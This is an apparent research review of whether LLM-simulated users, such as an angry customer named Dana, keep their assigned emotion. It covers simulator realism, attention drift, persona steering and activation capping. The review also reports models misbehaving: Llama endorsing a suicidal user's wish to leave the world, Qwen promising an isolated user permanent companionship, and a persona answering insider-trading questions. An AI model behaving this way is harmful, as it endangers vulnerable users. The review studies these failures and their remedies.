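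All three models did poorly at rejecting the weakened claims, but a psychologist who checked the claims considered both the exaggerated and the weakened versions correct, so agreeing with either wasn't necessarily a mistake. The evidence for an effect of wording is stronger because the claim itself stayed the same. The two firmer forms both ended with "Do you agree?", which may invite agreement, so the cleanest comparison is between those two.

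An agent could put equivalent pressure on Dana by asking whether she feels calmer, then suggesting that she sounds calmer, and finally asserting that she clearly is. The models in this study had no instruction about what the person felt, whereas Dana's prompt says that she is angry, which should make the claim easier to reject. But she might answer "No, I'm still furious!" and then write the rest of the message pleasantly, so a researcher would have to score both her answer to the claim and the tone of her next few replies.

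## Simulated customers and patients compared with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic simulated customers are by comparing messages from 31 language models with messages from 451 adults in the United States. The participants received instructions for customer-service tasks, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight, and chatted with an AI agent (GPT-5.2) as the customer. The models played the same customers in the same 165 tasks, also with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people each completed all the tasks, which shows how much people differ from each other.

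The study doesn't vary the customer's emotion, so it mostly shows how simulated customers behave by default. These are some of the differences between the people and GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

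People also blamed the agent more than simulated customers did. In one conversation, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the person playing the customer answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right reservation number and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation.

To compare a model with people on any of these measures, Zhou and colleagues calculate:

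similarity = 2 × smaller rate ÷ (model's rate + people's rate) × 100

For politeness, GPT-4o scored 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The best model averaged 60.8 across all the measures of communication style, while the groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. The models did better on a second average, which covers frustration, blame and changes of approach. GPT-5.1 reached 88.1 and the groups of people 93.5. But these are overall rates, and the program didn't check whether the agent had just made a mistake. A simulated customer could complain as often as people do but at the wrong moments.

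### Easier customers and more successful agents

With people as customers, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company that tested its service agent only on simulated customers could overestimate its success rate by as much as 14 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" for agents. Politeness is probably only part of the reason. Simulators also tend to give complete information at the start, whereas people often reveal it only when the agent asks. Some participants may also have misread their instructions. Four models trained to imitate people lowered the agent's success rate below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated customer is more realistic.

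Simulated customers may also be too easily satisfied. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the participants about their conversations, and rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than they did on a five-point scale. If Dana rates the service after her conversation, her rating could be too generous even if her messages sounded annoyed.

### Asking for frustration

Zhou and colleagues tried to remedy this by prompting the simulator, GPT-5-mini, to be more difficult on 50 of the tasks. The new prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

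| Share of messages | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Uncertain | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Frustrated or emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Suggest a different approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite but didn't make it more frustrated. This is weak evidence about emotional directives, because the prompt called for frustration only after errors, and as one instruction among many. The drop from 1.3% to 0.7% probably reflects only a few messages.

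A more serious problem is that the measure counts messages with words such as "frustrated", "annoyed" and "ugh", so it would miss the person who wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. It would count a line that GPT-4o wrote in another task, "Ugh, can't anything go right?", although this sounds more like a comedy character than a customer. Under the usual prompt, the simulator already scored exactly the same as people on this measure. A real angry customer might just write "No", so a researcher who tuned Dana's prompt to raise her score could end up with an unrealistic customer who keeps saying she is angry.

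### Complaints from real customers

The participants had no money at stake, so their messages may have been milder than real complaints. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records from real customers of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. The records cover three months of activity by 200 users, including their conversations with customer service. A model received a user's profile, earlier activity and the background to a conversation, then wrote in the user's place.

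Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each message as negative, neutral or positive. The real customers' messages were often strongly negative, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. The models were also more polite and less direct than the real customers. This supports the finding about politeness with evidence from a different country and from customers who had real problems.

The true difference may be larger, because Chen and colleagues removed abusive and violent content from the data. Their three labels also don't distinguish a mildly annoyed customer from a furious one.

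The simulated users also resembled each other too much. Chen and colleagues compared how much one user's behaviour varies over time with how much users differ from each other. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated users, so individual simulated users were much harder to tell apart. This comparison covers actions such as likes and shares, not tone. If tone follows the same pattern, a company that simulates 100 customers may find them all slightly dissatisfied and miss the few who would be furious.

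### Disagreement and pushback

Even a simulator that pushes back often enough may do so for the wrong reasons. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected points in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. A simulator then wrote the user's next message, and a model judge decided whether each message, simulated and real, disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's position.

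The comparison uses a "stance gap":

stance gap = (simulated pushback after disagreement − after agreement) − (real pushback after disagreement − after agreement)

A gap of zero means that disagreement changes the simulator's behaviour as much as it changes real users' behaviour. A negative gap means that the simulator reacts less than real users do.

| Simulator | Simulated users, after disagreement | Simulated users, after agreement | Real users, after disagreement | Real users, after agreement | Stance gap |
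|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 20.5% | 8.2% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 19.7% | 7.9% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 21.4% | 9.4% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 21.2% | 9.4% | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 21.2% | 9.4% | −0.05 |

Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often whether the assistant had agreed or disagreed. Sol, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus reacted to disagreement much more like real users, but they pushed back far too often overall. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, and the difference between Haiku's pushback rates after disagreement and after agreement isn't clearly different from Luna's or from zero.

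Luna also reacted to disagreement by claiming that the assistant had misunderstood ("I meant ..."). It did this in 21.2% of its replies, compared with 5.7% for real users. In about half of a sample of 40 such replies, Luna insisted on its original point in other words. Counting those as pushback reduces Luna's gap to between −0.08 and −0.05.

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a disagreement, Luna pushed back in 21.1% of cases when a judge considered the assistant correct and in 48.8% when the judge did not. Real users pushed back in 19.3% and 23.8% of cases, respectively. Luna also contradicted views it was supposed to express. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, writing as that user, explained what was wrong with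 it.

A model in the same family as Luna made these judgements of correctness, so they partly reflect what such models label as correct. When Claude Opus judged correctness instead, Luna's pushback still doubled from 25% to 50% after disagreements when the assistant was wrong, but real users' pushback also rose, from 14% to 27%.

If the shop's agent correctly tells Dana that the refund deadline has passed, a model like Luna might accept this because it is true. A real customer would probably care more about the refusal. That is a guess, because Huang studied ordinary chatbot users and didn't measure emotion. But it suggests a useful test, in which the agent refuses Dana's refund for a valid reason in half of the conversations and for an invalid reason in the other half.

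Showing Luna examples of real users' replies in similar situations didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. It helped more to instruct Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. With that instruction, Luna mostly stopped correcting its own position but still disputed most of the objections it considered wrong.

Most simulators in this study pushed back more often than people did, but those in the customer-service studies were too agreeable. The studies used different models and users. Disputing a fact is also different from blaming a service agent, so a simulator can be argumentative and still play an angry customer poorly.

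### Counselling clients who agree too easily

In counselling, resistance means that a client avoids a subject or limits what they say about it because talking about it is uncomfortable. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which simulated clients were unusually open, receptive and emotionally positive. They argue that prompts asking for less openness make these clients only superficially difficult. A simulated patient can have this problem and still exaggerate symptoms, as the simulated eating-disorder patients did.

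To train a more difficult simulated client, Liu and colleagues needed examples of resistance, but published counselling conversations contain few, partly because privacy and ethics rules filter them out. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite real conversations. It first summarised each client's problem, vulnerabilities, recent triggers and sources of support. It then looked for counsellor remarks likely to provoke that client, and rewrote the client's reply to show one of five kinds of resistance: controlling, emotional, defensive, avoidant or compliant. The dataset has 1,849 sessions, 1,761 of which contain resistance.

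ResistClient, their simulator, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained in two stages. In the first stage, it learned to imitate the rewritten conversations. In the second, it learned to reason before each reply about the client's profile, the current situation and the most fitting reaction. Experts rated each reasoning step, the reply, and how well the reply matched the chosen reaction, and this stage rewarded outputs with high ratings.

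In the main test, ResistClient and other models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, replied to the counsellor's lines from the original conversations. Experts scored each reply from 0 to 3 on whether it showed the reaction the model had chosen, whether resistance made sense at that point, and whether the reasoning was plausible. Liu and colleagues report that ResistClient did substantially better than existing simulators at being both challenging and believable.

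The comparison favours ResistClient because the client profiles came from the dataset built for its training. A model generated the examples of resistance, although counsellors checked the labels. The expert ratings are evidence that ResistClient behaves plausibly, which is weaker than evidence that it behaves like real clients who resist.

The rating of whether a reply shows the chosen reaction is close to a manipulation check. ResistClient chooses its own reaction before every reply, so the rating would need one change to test an assigned emotion. For Dana, the experts would compare each message with the anger in her directive.

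### Anger as a number outside the text

Another way to keep a simulated person from cheering up too quickly is to store the emotion separately from the conversation. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, do this in a test of how well models handle upset, hostile or disappointed people. A second model, usually Qwen3-Max, plays the user. The software stores two values for that user between 0 and 100, anger and trust, and each turn works as follows:

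1. The software puts the current values into the simulator's prompt, along with the user's character and goal.
2. The simulator assesses the tested model's latest reply. For example, it considers whether the reply addressed the user's main need and added anything new.
3. It chooses a change in anger and a change in trust. A token gesture is worth 1 or 2 points, a concrete response 3 to 5, and a reply that really shifts the user's attitude 6 to 8. Changes of up to 10 are possible after an insult or a breakthrough.
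4. It writes the user's next message in a tone that fits the new values. Anger above 60 calls for sharp, clipped messages, and trust below 20 for short or cold ones. Trust above 60 allows the user to soften.
5. The software adds the changes to the stored values and uses the results in the next prompt.

Suppose Dana starts with an anger of 75, and the agent apologises warmly but offers nothing. The simulator might lower her anger by 2 points, to 73. At that rate, bringing her below 60 would take eight apologies, and probably more, because the simulator is instructed to give less credit for repeated strategies. But two very good replies, worth 8 points each, would bring her to 59. The limits prevent a sudden reversal like Alex's in the conversation with Marie but still allow Dana to soften within a few turns.

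The stored values also remind the model of its emotion before every message, much as the negotiation systems do by choosing an emotion for each turn. If Dana stayed angry longer with this method, a researcher would have to test whether the limits or the reminders were responsible. One version could show the same anger value every turn, and another could let the value change without limits.

Zhu and colleagues score the tested model by how far it moves each value from its starting point towards a realistic target:

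score = (final value − starting value) ÷ (target value − starting value)

If Dana's anger starts at 75, the target is 30 and she ends at 52, her anger has fallen by 23 of the 45 points needed, so the anger score is 0.51. Movement in the wrong direction gives a negative score, measured against a separate value for failure. The overall score is the average of the anger and trust scores.

In scenarios where the model had to refuse a demand, all 15 tested models averaged negative scores, so the simulated users generally ended in a worse state than they began. In one example, a customer demanded a refund three weeks after the deadline. A small model kept repeating the policy, and the customer's anger ended at 91. After training on *EIBench*, the same model asked what was wrong and offered credit and a fix, and the anger ended at 52. Politeness alone did not calm these simulated users, at least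 in the stored values.

### A fixed emotion with changing expression

*τ-Emotion-Bench* gives its simulated user one description of emotion and manner for the whole conversation, and the software stores no running value. The simulator can still react differently to progress and to repeated questions, because it also receives the conversation so far.

| | *EIBench* | *τ-Emotion-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
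| What stays fixed | The user's character, goal and rules | The emotion, politeness, urgency and trust |
| What changes | Anger and trust values, and the tone | Only how the user expresses the emotion |
| Limit on each change | Usually 8 points, at most 10 | None |
| What the simulator receives each turn | The current values | The original description |
| How an unhappy user can leave | The user can stop if the conversation goes nowhere | The user can end the conversation as dissatisfied |

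Two sample conversations, with a person acting as the service agent, show how much freedom this leaves. In the first, the customer is "jumpy" and needs quick reassurance about a payment. She starts out stressed, grows increasingly grateful after the agent fixes the payment, and calls the agent amazing by the end. This is a believable reaction to good service, but if the assigned emotion was supposed to last, she lost it well before the end.

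In the second, the customer is anxious, hurried and sceptical about activating a new phone. He stays tense through the last request, which ends with "Do it now", but by then a reader would probably call him irritated rather than anxious. Valence and arousal scores alone might not show this change.

### Checking that the user sounded angry

Neither benchmark reports a check that the simulated users' messages showed the intended emotion. In a study for *EIBench*, 42 annotators each played the upset user in conversations with two models and chose the one that handled the situation better. The model ranking from their 4,416 comparisons correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from the Qwen3-Max simulator and at 0.70 with the ranking from a DeepSeek simulator. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks models sensibly, but the annotators replaced the simulator, so they never judged whether its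 messages sounded angry.

Like a self-report, the anger value could stay high while the messages became courteous, so it can't show whether the user still sounds angry. Raters could check this by reading the messages without seeing the values and estimating the user's anger. They could use the scale Zhu and colleagues used to set the starting and target values. On that scale, 41 to 60 means visibly upset with a sharp or distant tone, and 61 to 80 means strongly negative, perhaps with a threat to complain.

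In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a model judge reviewed the failed conversations for user messages that contradicted the task, and found confirmed errors in 1.1% of failed attempts. In human trials, a person acting as the agent could complete some tasks that every model had failed. These checks support the claim that the tasks are fair, but they don't test whether the simulated users keep their assigned emotion.

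Some indirect evidence suggests that the assigned emotion has an effect. Among failed conversations generated as training data, frustrated users appeared in 13.7% of those that ended because the user was dissatisfied and 9.1% of the others. For exasperated users, the figures were 6.8% and 3.2%. Like the deal rates of angry buyers, these differences show that the assigned emotion influenced decisions, but not that the messages sounded frustrated.

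The choice of simulator also made a large difference. The agent GLM-5.3 completed 51.9% of the tasks when Qwen3-235B played the users and 78.6% when GLM-5.2 did. One simulator may have been more emotional, less clear about the task, or quicker to end a conversation, but we can't tell which without measuring the emotion in the messages.

### When softening is realistic

Researchers cannot judge a conditional directive without knowing what makes real people soften, and the human data in these studies show this only in part.

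The clearest evidence comes from Huang. Real users pushed back less when the assistant agreed with them, but they rarely expressed appreciation or acceptance. They acknowledged the assistant's reply in 2.1% of cases after a disagreement and 5.5% after an agreement, while Luna did so in 15.9% and 26.0%. So a person who stops arguing has not necessarily become friendly. If an agent admits that the shop was at fault, a realistic next message from Dana might just be "So when do I get my money?"

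Some people also leave the conversation instead of softening. Real users were slightly more likely to stop replying after a disagreement, while the simulators rarely stopped even though their prompt allowed it. A test that requires Dana to answer ten times rules out this reaction, and may record her as calmer or angrier when a real customer would have closed the chat.

Existing rules about timing come from simulator designers rather than from observations of people. In one *EIBench* scenario, the instructions for a woman who is furious with a friend include "Do not soften within the first 3–4 turns". This works like a directive that is fixed for those turns and conditional afterwards. Liu and colleagues set a maximum duration instead. When they added resistance to a conversation, they changed only the client's reply and up to three turns after it, and allowed one main episode per session.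 ResistClient may have learned from this that resistance passes quickly, whatever the counsellor does.

Researchers could replace such rules with measurements from existing conversations. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations in which people played customers, and the *EIBench* annotators played upset users thousands of times. Raters could score the person's anger just before and after each apology, explanation, refusal and solution to measure, for example, how often an apology without a refund makes someone noticeably less angry. Because the annotators were acting too, researchers could compare the results with records of real complaints, such as those from Kuaishou, to check whether people soften more readily when nothing real is at stake.

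## Evidence on why the assigned emotion is lost

A customer who softens because the shop has earned it and a customer who softens because the model has lost the directive can write exactly the same message. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what caused the change. There are five plausible explanations, and several can be true at once:

1. The directive loses influence as text accumulates, because it makes up less and less of the model's input.
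2. The model returns to its default tone, whatever the other party does.
3. Training for agreeableness or safety makes hostile roles hard to play in the first place.
4. The model imitates its counterpart.
5. The scene has changed, for example because the agent has refunded the money, and the model reasonably updates the character's mood.

### Crossing the emotion with the counterpart

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by assigning anger to half of the characters and calm to the other half, then pairing each character with a hostile or kind agent. The kind agent should sympathise without solving the problem. Otherwise, the refund rather than the kindness might soften Dana. An extra group with a curt agent who refunds the money would test the effect of the refund without the kindness.

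| Assigned emotion and counterpart | Return to default | Resistance to hostile roles | Imitation | Reasonable updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, with a hostile agent | Softens | Mild from the start | Stays angry | Stays angry |
| Angry, with a kind agent who solves nothing | Softens | Mild from the start | Softens | Stays angry |
| Angry, with a curt agent who refunds the money | Softens | Mild from the start | Stays angry | Softens |
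| Calm, with a hostile debtor | Stays calm | Stays calm | Turns angry | May become irritated |
| Calm, with a kind debtor | Stays calm | Stays calm | Stays calm | Stays calm |

The case of a calm debt collector facing a hostile debtor is especially useful for distinguishing imitation from a return to the model's default tone. That tone is already calm, so the collector should turn angry if the model is imitating the debtor, but not if it is returning to its default.

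A model might lose its assigned anger because it resists hostile roles or because it returns to its default tone. These explanations differ mainly in timing. A model that resists hostile roles should be too mild in its first reply, while one that returns to its default should start out angry and soften later. Testing other emotions would also help tell them apart, because if a grieving or giddy character loses its emotion too, resistance to hostility can't be the reason.

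The table leaves out the fading directive because this explanation predicts that obedience weakens in every row, but not what replaces the assigned emotion. The replacement has to come from something else, such as the default tone or the counterpart's tone. The explanation does predict that long messages weaken the emotion more than short ones, and that repeating the directive restores it.

Suppose raters score the anger in each character's tenth reply from 0 to 10. Angry characters average 8 with hostile counterparts and 4 with kind ones, and calm characters average 3 and 1. Then:

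effect of the counterpart = ((8 − 4) + (3 − 1)) ÷ 2 = 3

effect of the directive = ((8 − 3) + (4 − 1)) ÷ 2 = 4

If the model had returned completely to its default, all four averages would be the same, so neither the directive nor the counterpart would have an effect. If it had only imitated the counterpart, the directive would have no effect and the counterpart would have a large one. In the 20-round conversations between speakers with opposite moods, unhappy speakers became more cheerful and some calm ones became livelier, which fits a mixture of returning to the default and imitating the counterpart.

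### Does the directive lose influence?

When a language model produces a new word, its attention weights determine how much each earlier word contributes. One natural guess is that the system prompt's share of attention shrinks as the conversation grows.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Two copies of Llama 2 70B, each with its own instruction, talked for eight rounds. To check whether a model still followed its instruction at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed test question and used a short program to score the answer from 0 to 1.

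The 100 instructions tested range from replying in French to remembering certain facts. At least one tells the model to show an emotion: "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy." Its test question asks about the model's most disappointing experience, which makes joy harder to keep up. Averaged over 200 conversations with randomly paired instructions, the models followed their instructions less and less as the conversations went on. This average covers all kinds of instruction, so it doesn't measure how fast joy faded.

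Li and colleagues examined attention in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. Over 12 conversations, they tracked one of its attention heads, each of which weights the earlier text differently. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before its next one. If the growing text were simply diluting the prompt, the share would shrink a little with every word, including the model's own.

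One proposed explanation is geometric. It rests on a proof that, in a simplified model, the text a language model generates stays within a narrow range of directions set by the system prompt, while text from somebody else can widen that range. If this holds for real models, a long message from the agent should weaken Dana's directive more than an equally long one from Dana. Varying the length of each side's messages separately would test this.

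The drop in attention and the loss of obedience happened together, which is only a correlation. Li and colleagues therefore also changed the attention directly:

new share of attention on the system prompt = (old share)^k

The setting k lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values have a stronger effect. If the system prompt receives 10% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to about 32%, and the share left for everything else shrinks accordingly. Changing the attention this way made Llama 2 70B follow its instructions better over 16-turn conversations, but small values of k lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages also helped, less than changing the attention early in the conversation but more later on.

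This is causal evidence that more attention to an instruction makes a model follow it more closely. It is weaker evidence that falling attention caused the loss, because extra attention could also make up for other causes, such as a pull towards the default tone or the partner's tone. The Llama 2 models are also old, and newer models may distribute their attention differently.

Reminding a model of its role doesn't always keep its replies consistent with that role. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, the software repeated each model's role at every step and regenerated a reply if the model lost track of it. Even so, a judge found that only about 66% of the lines by Llama 8B's simulated therapy patients agreed with their descriptions. At least part of the problem must therefore have a cause other than the instruction being too far back in the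 conversation. Some of the lines may have contradicted the descriptions from the first reply, which would be poor acting rather than drift.

### Measuring distance from the default assistant

In long conversations with a neutral partner, characters such as Gaston moved towards the model's default behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* offers a way to see such a move inside the model. The study used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. It also answered the questions as itself. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at each layer and averaged it over the replies that fitted the role. They then calculated:

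Assistant Axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the roles

A later reply's position along this direction measures how close the model is to its usual assistant character. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models along it. Steering away from the assistant made them more willing to take on the character they were given. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, stopped saying that Alibaba had developed it and instead claimed to come from São Paulo. When a prompt told the models to play a harmful character, steering them towards the assistant led to fewer harmful answers.

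Gemma's default activity was most similar to traits such as "calm" and "methodical", and Llama's to traits such as "patient" and "diplomatic". "Petty" and "sarcastic" were among the least similar traits for Llama. A model playing a calm debt collector therefore probably starts close to its default, while one playing Dana has to stay far from it. This fits the prediction that calm is easier to maintain than anger, but a role's distance from the default doesn't by itself prove that the model tends to return to the default.

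One conversation shows a model drifting out of its assigned role. The first message told Qwen to be an information broker for insider trading, and its internal activity moved far from that of its default assistant persona. It stayed there while the user asked about the broker's background, but moved back when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough explanations, Qwen refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

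This is a single case study, and the role came from a user message instead of the system prompt, but it suggests that certain tasks bring back the model's default assistant voice. Dana might sound more like an assistant if the agent asks her to explain the machine's fault step by step than if the agent asks how the breakdown has affected her week.

In the study's conversations where the model had no assigned role, the content of the other party's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The latest message was a strong predictor of position by itself, which fits imitation or updating better than slow decay, where the number of turns would be important. This is a correlation, because messages also change as a conversation develops,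 and it may not hold for a model with an assigned emotion.

### Drift with distressed users, and a way to limit it

Most of the drift that *The Assistant Axis* measured goes in the opposite direction from Dana's. The models had no role to play and moved away from their default, especially when users disclosed emotional troubles. In one conversation, a simulated user became attached to Llama and eventually wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea without recognising the danger. In another, Qwen promised an isolated user that it would be with them forever and didn't encourage them to see other people.

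The researchers limited this drift with a method called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis, τ, and changes the model's activity only when it falls below that minimum:

new activity = old activity + (τ − position) × axis

They set τ near the default assistant's average position and applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that told the models to play harmful characters, the limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The researchers also replayed the conversations with distressed users, sending the same user messages. With the limit in place, the models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress.

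The user's messages were identical in the replays, so the limit must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that the model's position on the axis affects what it writes. However, the 60% figure comes from single harmful requests, and the evidence from long conversations is a few examples.

Dana would need the reverse, a maximum position that keeps the model from getting too close to its default. The formula allows this, but the study didn't test it as a way to preserve a role. It probably wouldn't be enough, because distance from the default doesn't specify an emotion. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma very far from the default, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose, which wouldn't suit a complaint about a washing machine.

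### The parts of a model that produce anger

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* looked for components that produce specific emotions. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and 480 descriptions of everyday events, such as a work meeting with a good, neutral or bad outcome. The descriptions contained no emotion words. The method has four steps:

1. The model replies to every event in each of six emotions, and the researchers record its internal activity just before it starts writing.
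2. For each event, they subtract the average activity across the six emotions. This removes what the replies have in common, such as the meeting, and leaves what is specific to anger or joy.
3. They look for the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to each emotion. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion's internal signal, while switching off random ones hardly affected it.
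4. They combine the strongest components across layers into an "emotion circuit". To produce anger, they remove the emotional instruction and add the activity typical of angry replies to those components.

The researchers compared this with prompting and with steering (also called vector injection). They tested on 480 new events and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o mini judged to express the target emotion.

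| Method | Llama, all six emotions | Llama, anger | Qwen, all six emotions | Qwen, anger | Qwen, happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 98.96% | 100% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| Steering | 91.22% | 93.3% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 93.3% |
| Emotion circuits | 99.65% | 98.1% | 66.2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

The 99.65% success rate is only slightly higher than prompting's. It corresponds to about 10 failures in 2,880 replies, compared with about 30, and prompting did better for anger. The judge was also told which emotion to look for, which may have raised all the scores. The advantage over steering is clearer, mostly because steering produced surprise in only 67.7% of Llama's replies.

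These interventions show that a small set of components can produce an emotion without an instruction. They don't show why an emotion disappears, because the model wrote only one short reply each time. To find out, a researcher could record the strength of the anger signal before each of Dana's replies. If the signal weakens as her messages become polite, the model has stopped producing anger. If it stays strong, something later in the model is probably suppressing it.

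Such measurements may also be possible in commercial models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) calls these representations "emotion vectors" and describes research on how they influence behaviour. A company with access to its model's internal activity could use such vectors to track an assigned emotion from turn to turn.

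### Does training suppress anger?

The Qwen results look like evidence that training makes the model resist unpleasant emotions. Steering almost never produced anger, sadness, fear or disgust, but it produced happiness and surprise more than 90% of the time. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* suggests that safety training is the likely reason.

Qwen expressed anger in 95.8% of its replies when the prompt simply asked for it, which is a serious problem for the explanation that safety training prevented it from expressing anger. The training may block only direct interference such as steering, or the steering settings that suited Llama may not have suited Qwen. Disgust also fits the safety-training explanation poorly, since steering produced it in 3.7% of replies and the emotion circuit produced it in 100%. The study didn't compare versions of Qwen with and without safety training, so its results don't establish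 the cause.

The comparison of OLMo before and after preference training is better evidence, but it measured how faithfully the model played immoral characters rather than angry ones. The low scores for villains in Moral RolePlay have the same limitation, and they come from models that differ in many other ways.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas* describes a case closer to an assigned emotion, in which simulated patients with depression tend to be "cured" and become cheerful after only a few turns with a therapist. The paper suggests that training on human feedback is partly responsible because it often makes models overly cheerful. This is plausible, but the paper didn't test it. The model playing the patient could also have returned to its default manner for another reason, copied the therapist's tone, or responded too strongly to good advice.

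### Imitating the other party

Li and colleagues measured imitation directly by asking each model the test question for its partner's instruction as well as its own. For example, if the partner was supposed to be joyful, they checked whether the model had become joyful too. Over the eight rounds, models increasingly followed their partner's instruction, which they had never received.

The researchers paired the instructions at random, so the partner's text is a likely cause. The result is less clear for emotion, because a model that becomes joyful with a joyful partner may be imitating it or returning to its own friendly default tone. A furious partner would be a better test, because a model that turned furious couldn't be returning to its default.

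Li and colleagues also had the models talk to a partner that had no instruction, and concluded that the partner's instruction didn't explain why the models stopped following their own. Models can therefore stop following an instruction even when there is no competing one to copy.

### Confusion about who is speaking

Conversations between two models can also go wrong through echoing, in which one speaker takes over the other's identity, point of view or goals. If Dana began offering the agent a refund, she would be echoing him. She would no longer sound angry because the model playing her had switched to his role.

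*SPASM* tested a remedy that stores each message under its speaker's name instead of "assistant" or "user". Before a model replies, the software labels the model's own earlier messages "self" and the other party's "partner", without changing the wording or order of the messages.

Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the sampled conversations with the usual labels, depending on which models took the two roles, and in none with the new labels. A model judge still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations with the new labels, so a researcher relying only on the judge would have underestimated how well they worked.

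The new labels also made the characters' answers about their own emotions drift less. The effect was fairly large when GPT-4o mini played both sides (d = 0.75) and smaller for Qwen-Plus (0.41) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.27). These self-reports measure how stable the answers were, not how well the characters followed their instructions.

Only the labels changed, so the result is strong causal evidence that confusion about the speaker contributes to lost roles. This confusion can't explain every loss of emotion, because drift became smaller but didn't disappear. The result also doesn't show that models copy a partner's mood. A model can keep track of its role as Dana and still soften its tone because the agent is pleasant. Studies of emotional imitation should use clear speaker labels or count echoing separately.

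### Turning an emotion on and off between turns

If an emotion lasts because the model keeps producing it internally, it should disappear when an intervention ends, but it might persist if the earlier text is enough to sustain it. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, ran an experiment that could help distinguish these possibilities. In a text-message conversation, Llama 3.1 8B wrote two replies to a friend with a problem, played by Mistral 7B. The researchers steered Llama towards emotional support or openness about feelings in both replies, only the first, only the second, or neither.

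Three people rated a sample of the replies on scales from 1 to 5:

| Replies with steering | Emotional quality | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.07 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| First only | 3.18 | 3.88 | 3.37 |
| Second only | 3.05 | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Both | 3.39 | 3.41 | 3.44 |

Steering only the first reply received a high naturalness score, which Chebrolu and colleagues take as a sign of "representational momentum", meaning that the effect of steering continues after the steering stops. The ratings are too few to support this. Each condition had 10 to 38 rated items, and no difference between the multi-turn conditions was statistically significant.

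The automatic scores are even less encouraging. The share of positive replies was 0.33 in the comparison condition and about 0.78 whether the researchers steered both replies or neither. Steering therefore can't explain the increase, although the study reports clear effects of steering on single replies.

Even if warmth clearly carries over to the second reply when steering stops after the first, Mistral could be reacting to a warmer conversation. The warm first message and the friend's response to it remain in the conversation, and Mistral was instructed to share more with a supportive partner and to become reserved with a cold one.

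The same design would work well for Dana if a second version were added. In the first version, a researcher could steer her first message towards anger, switch the steering off, and check whether her next message is still angry. In the second, the researcher would also rewrite her first message in neutral words before the model continues, but leave the agent's answer unchanged. If the anger then disappeared, Dana's own earlier words must have sustained it.

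### When the scene should change the emotion
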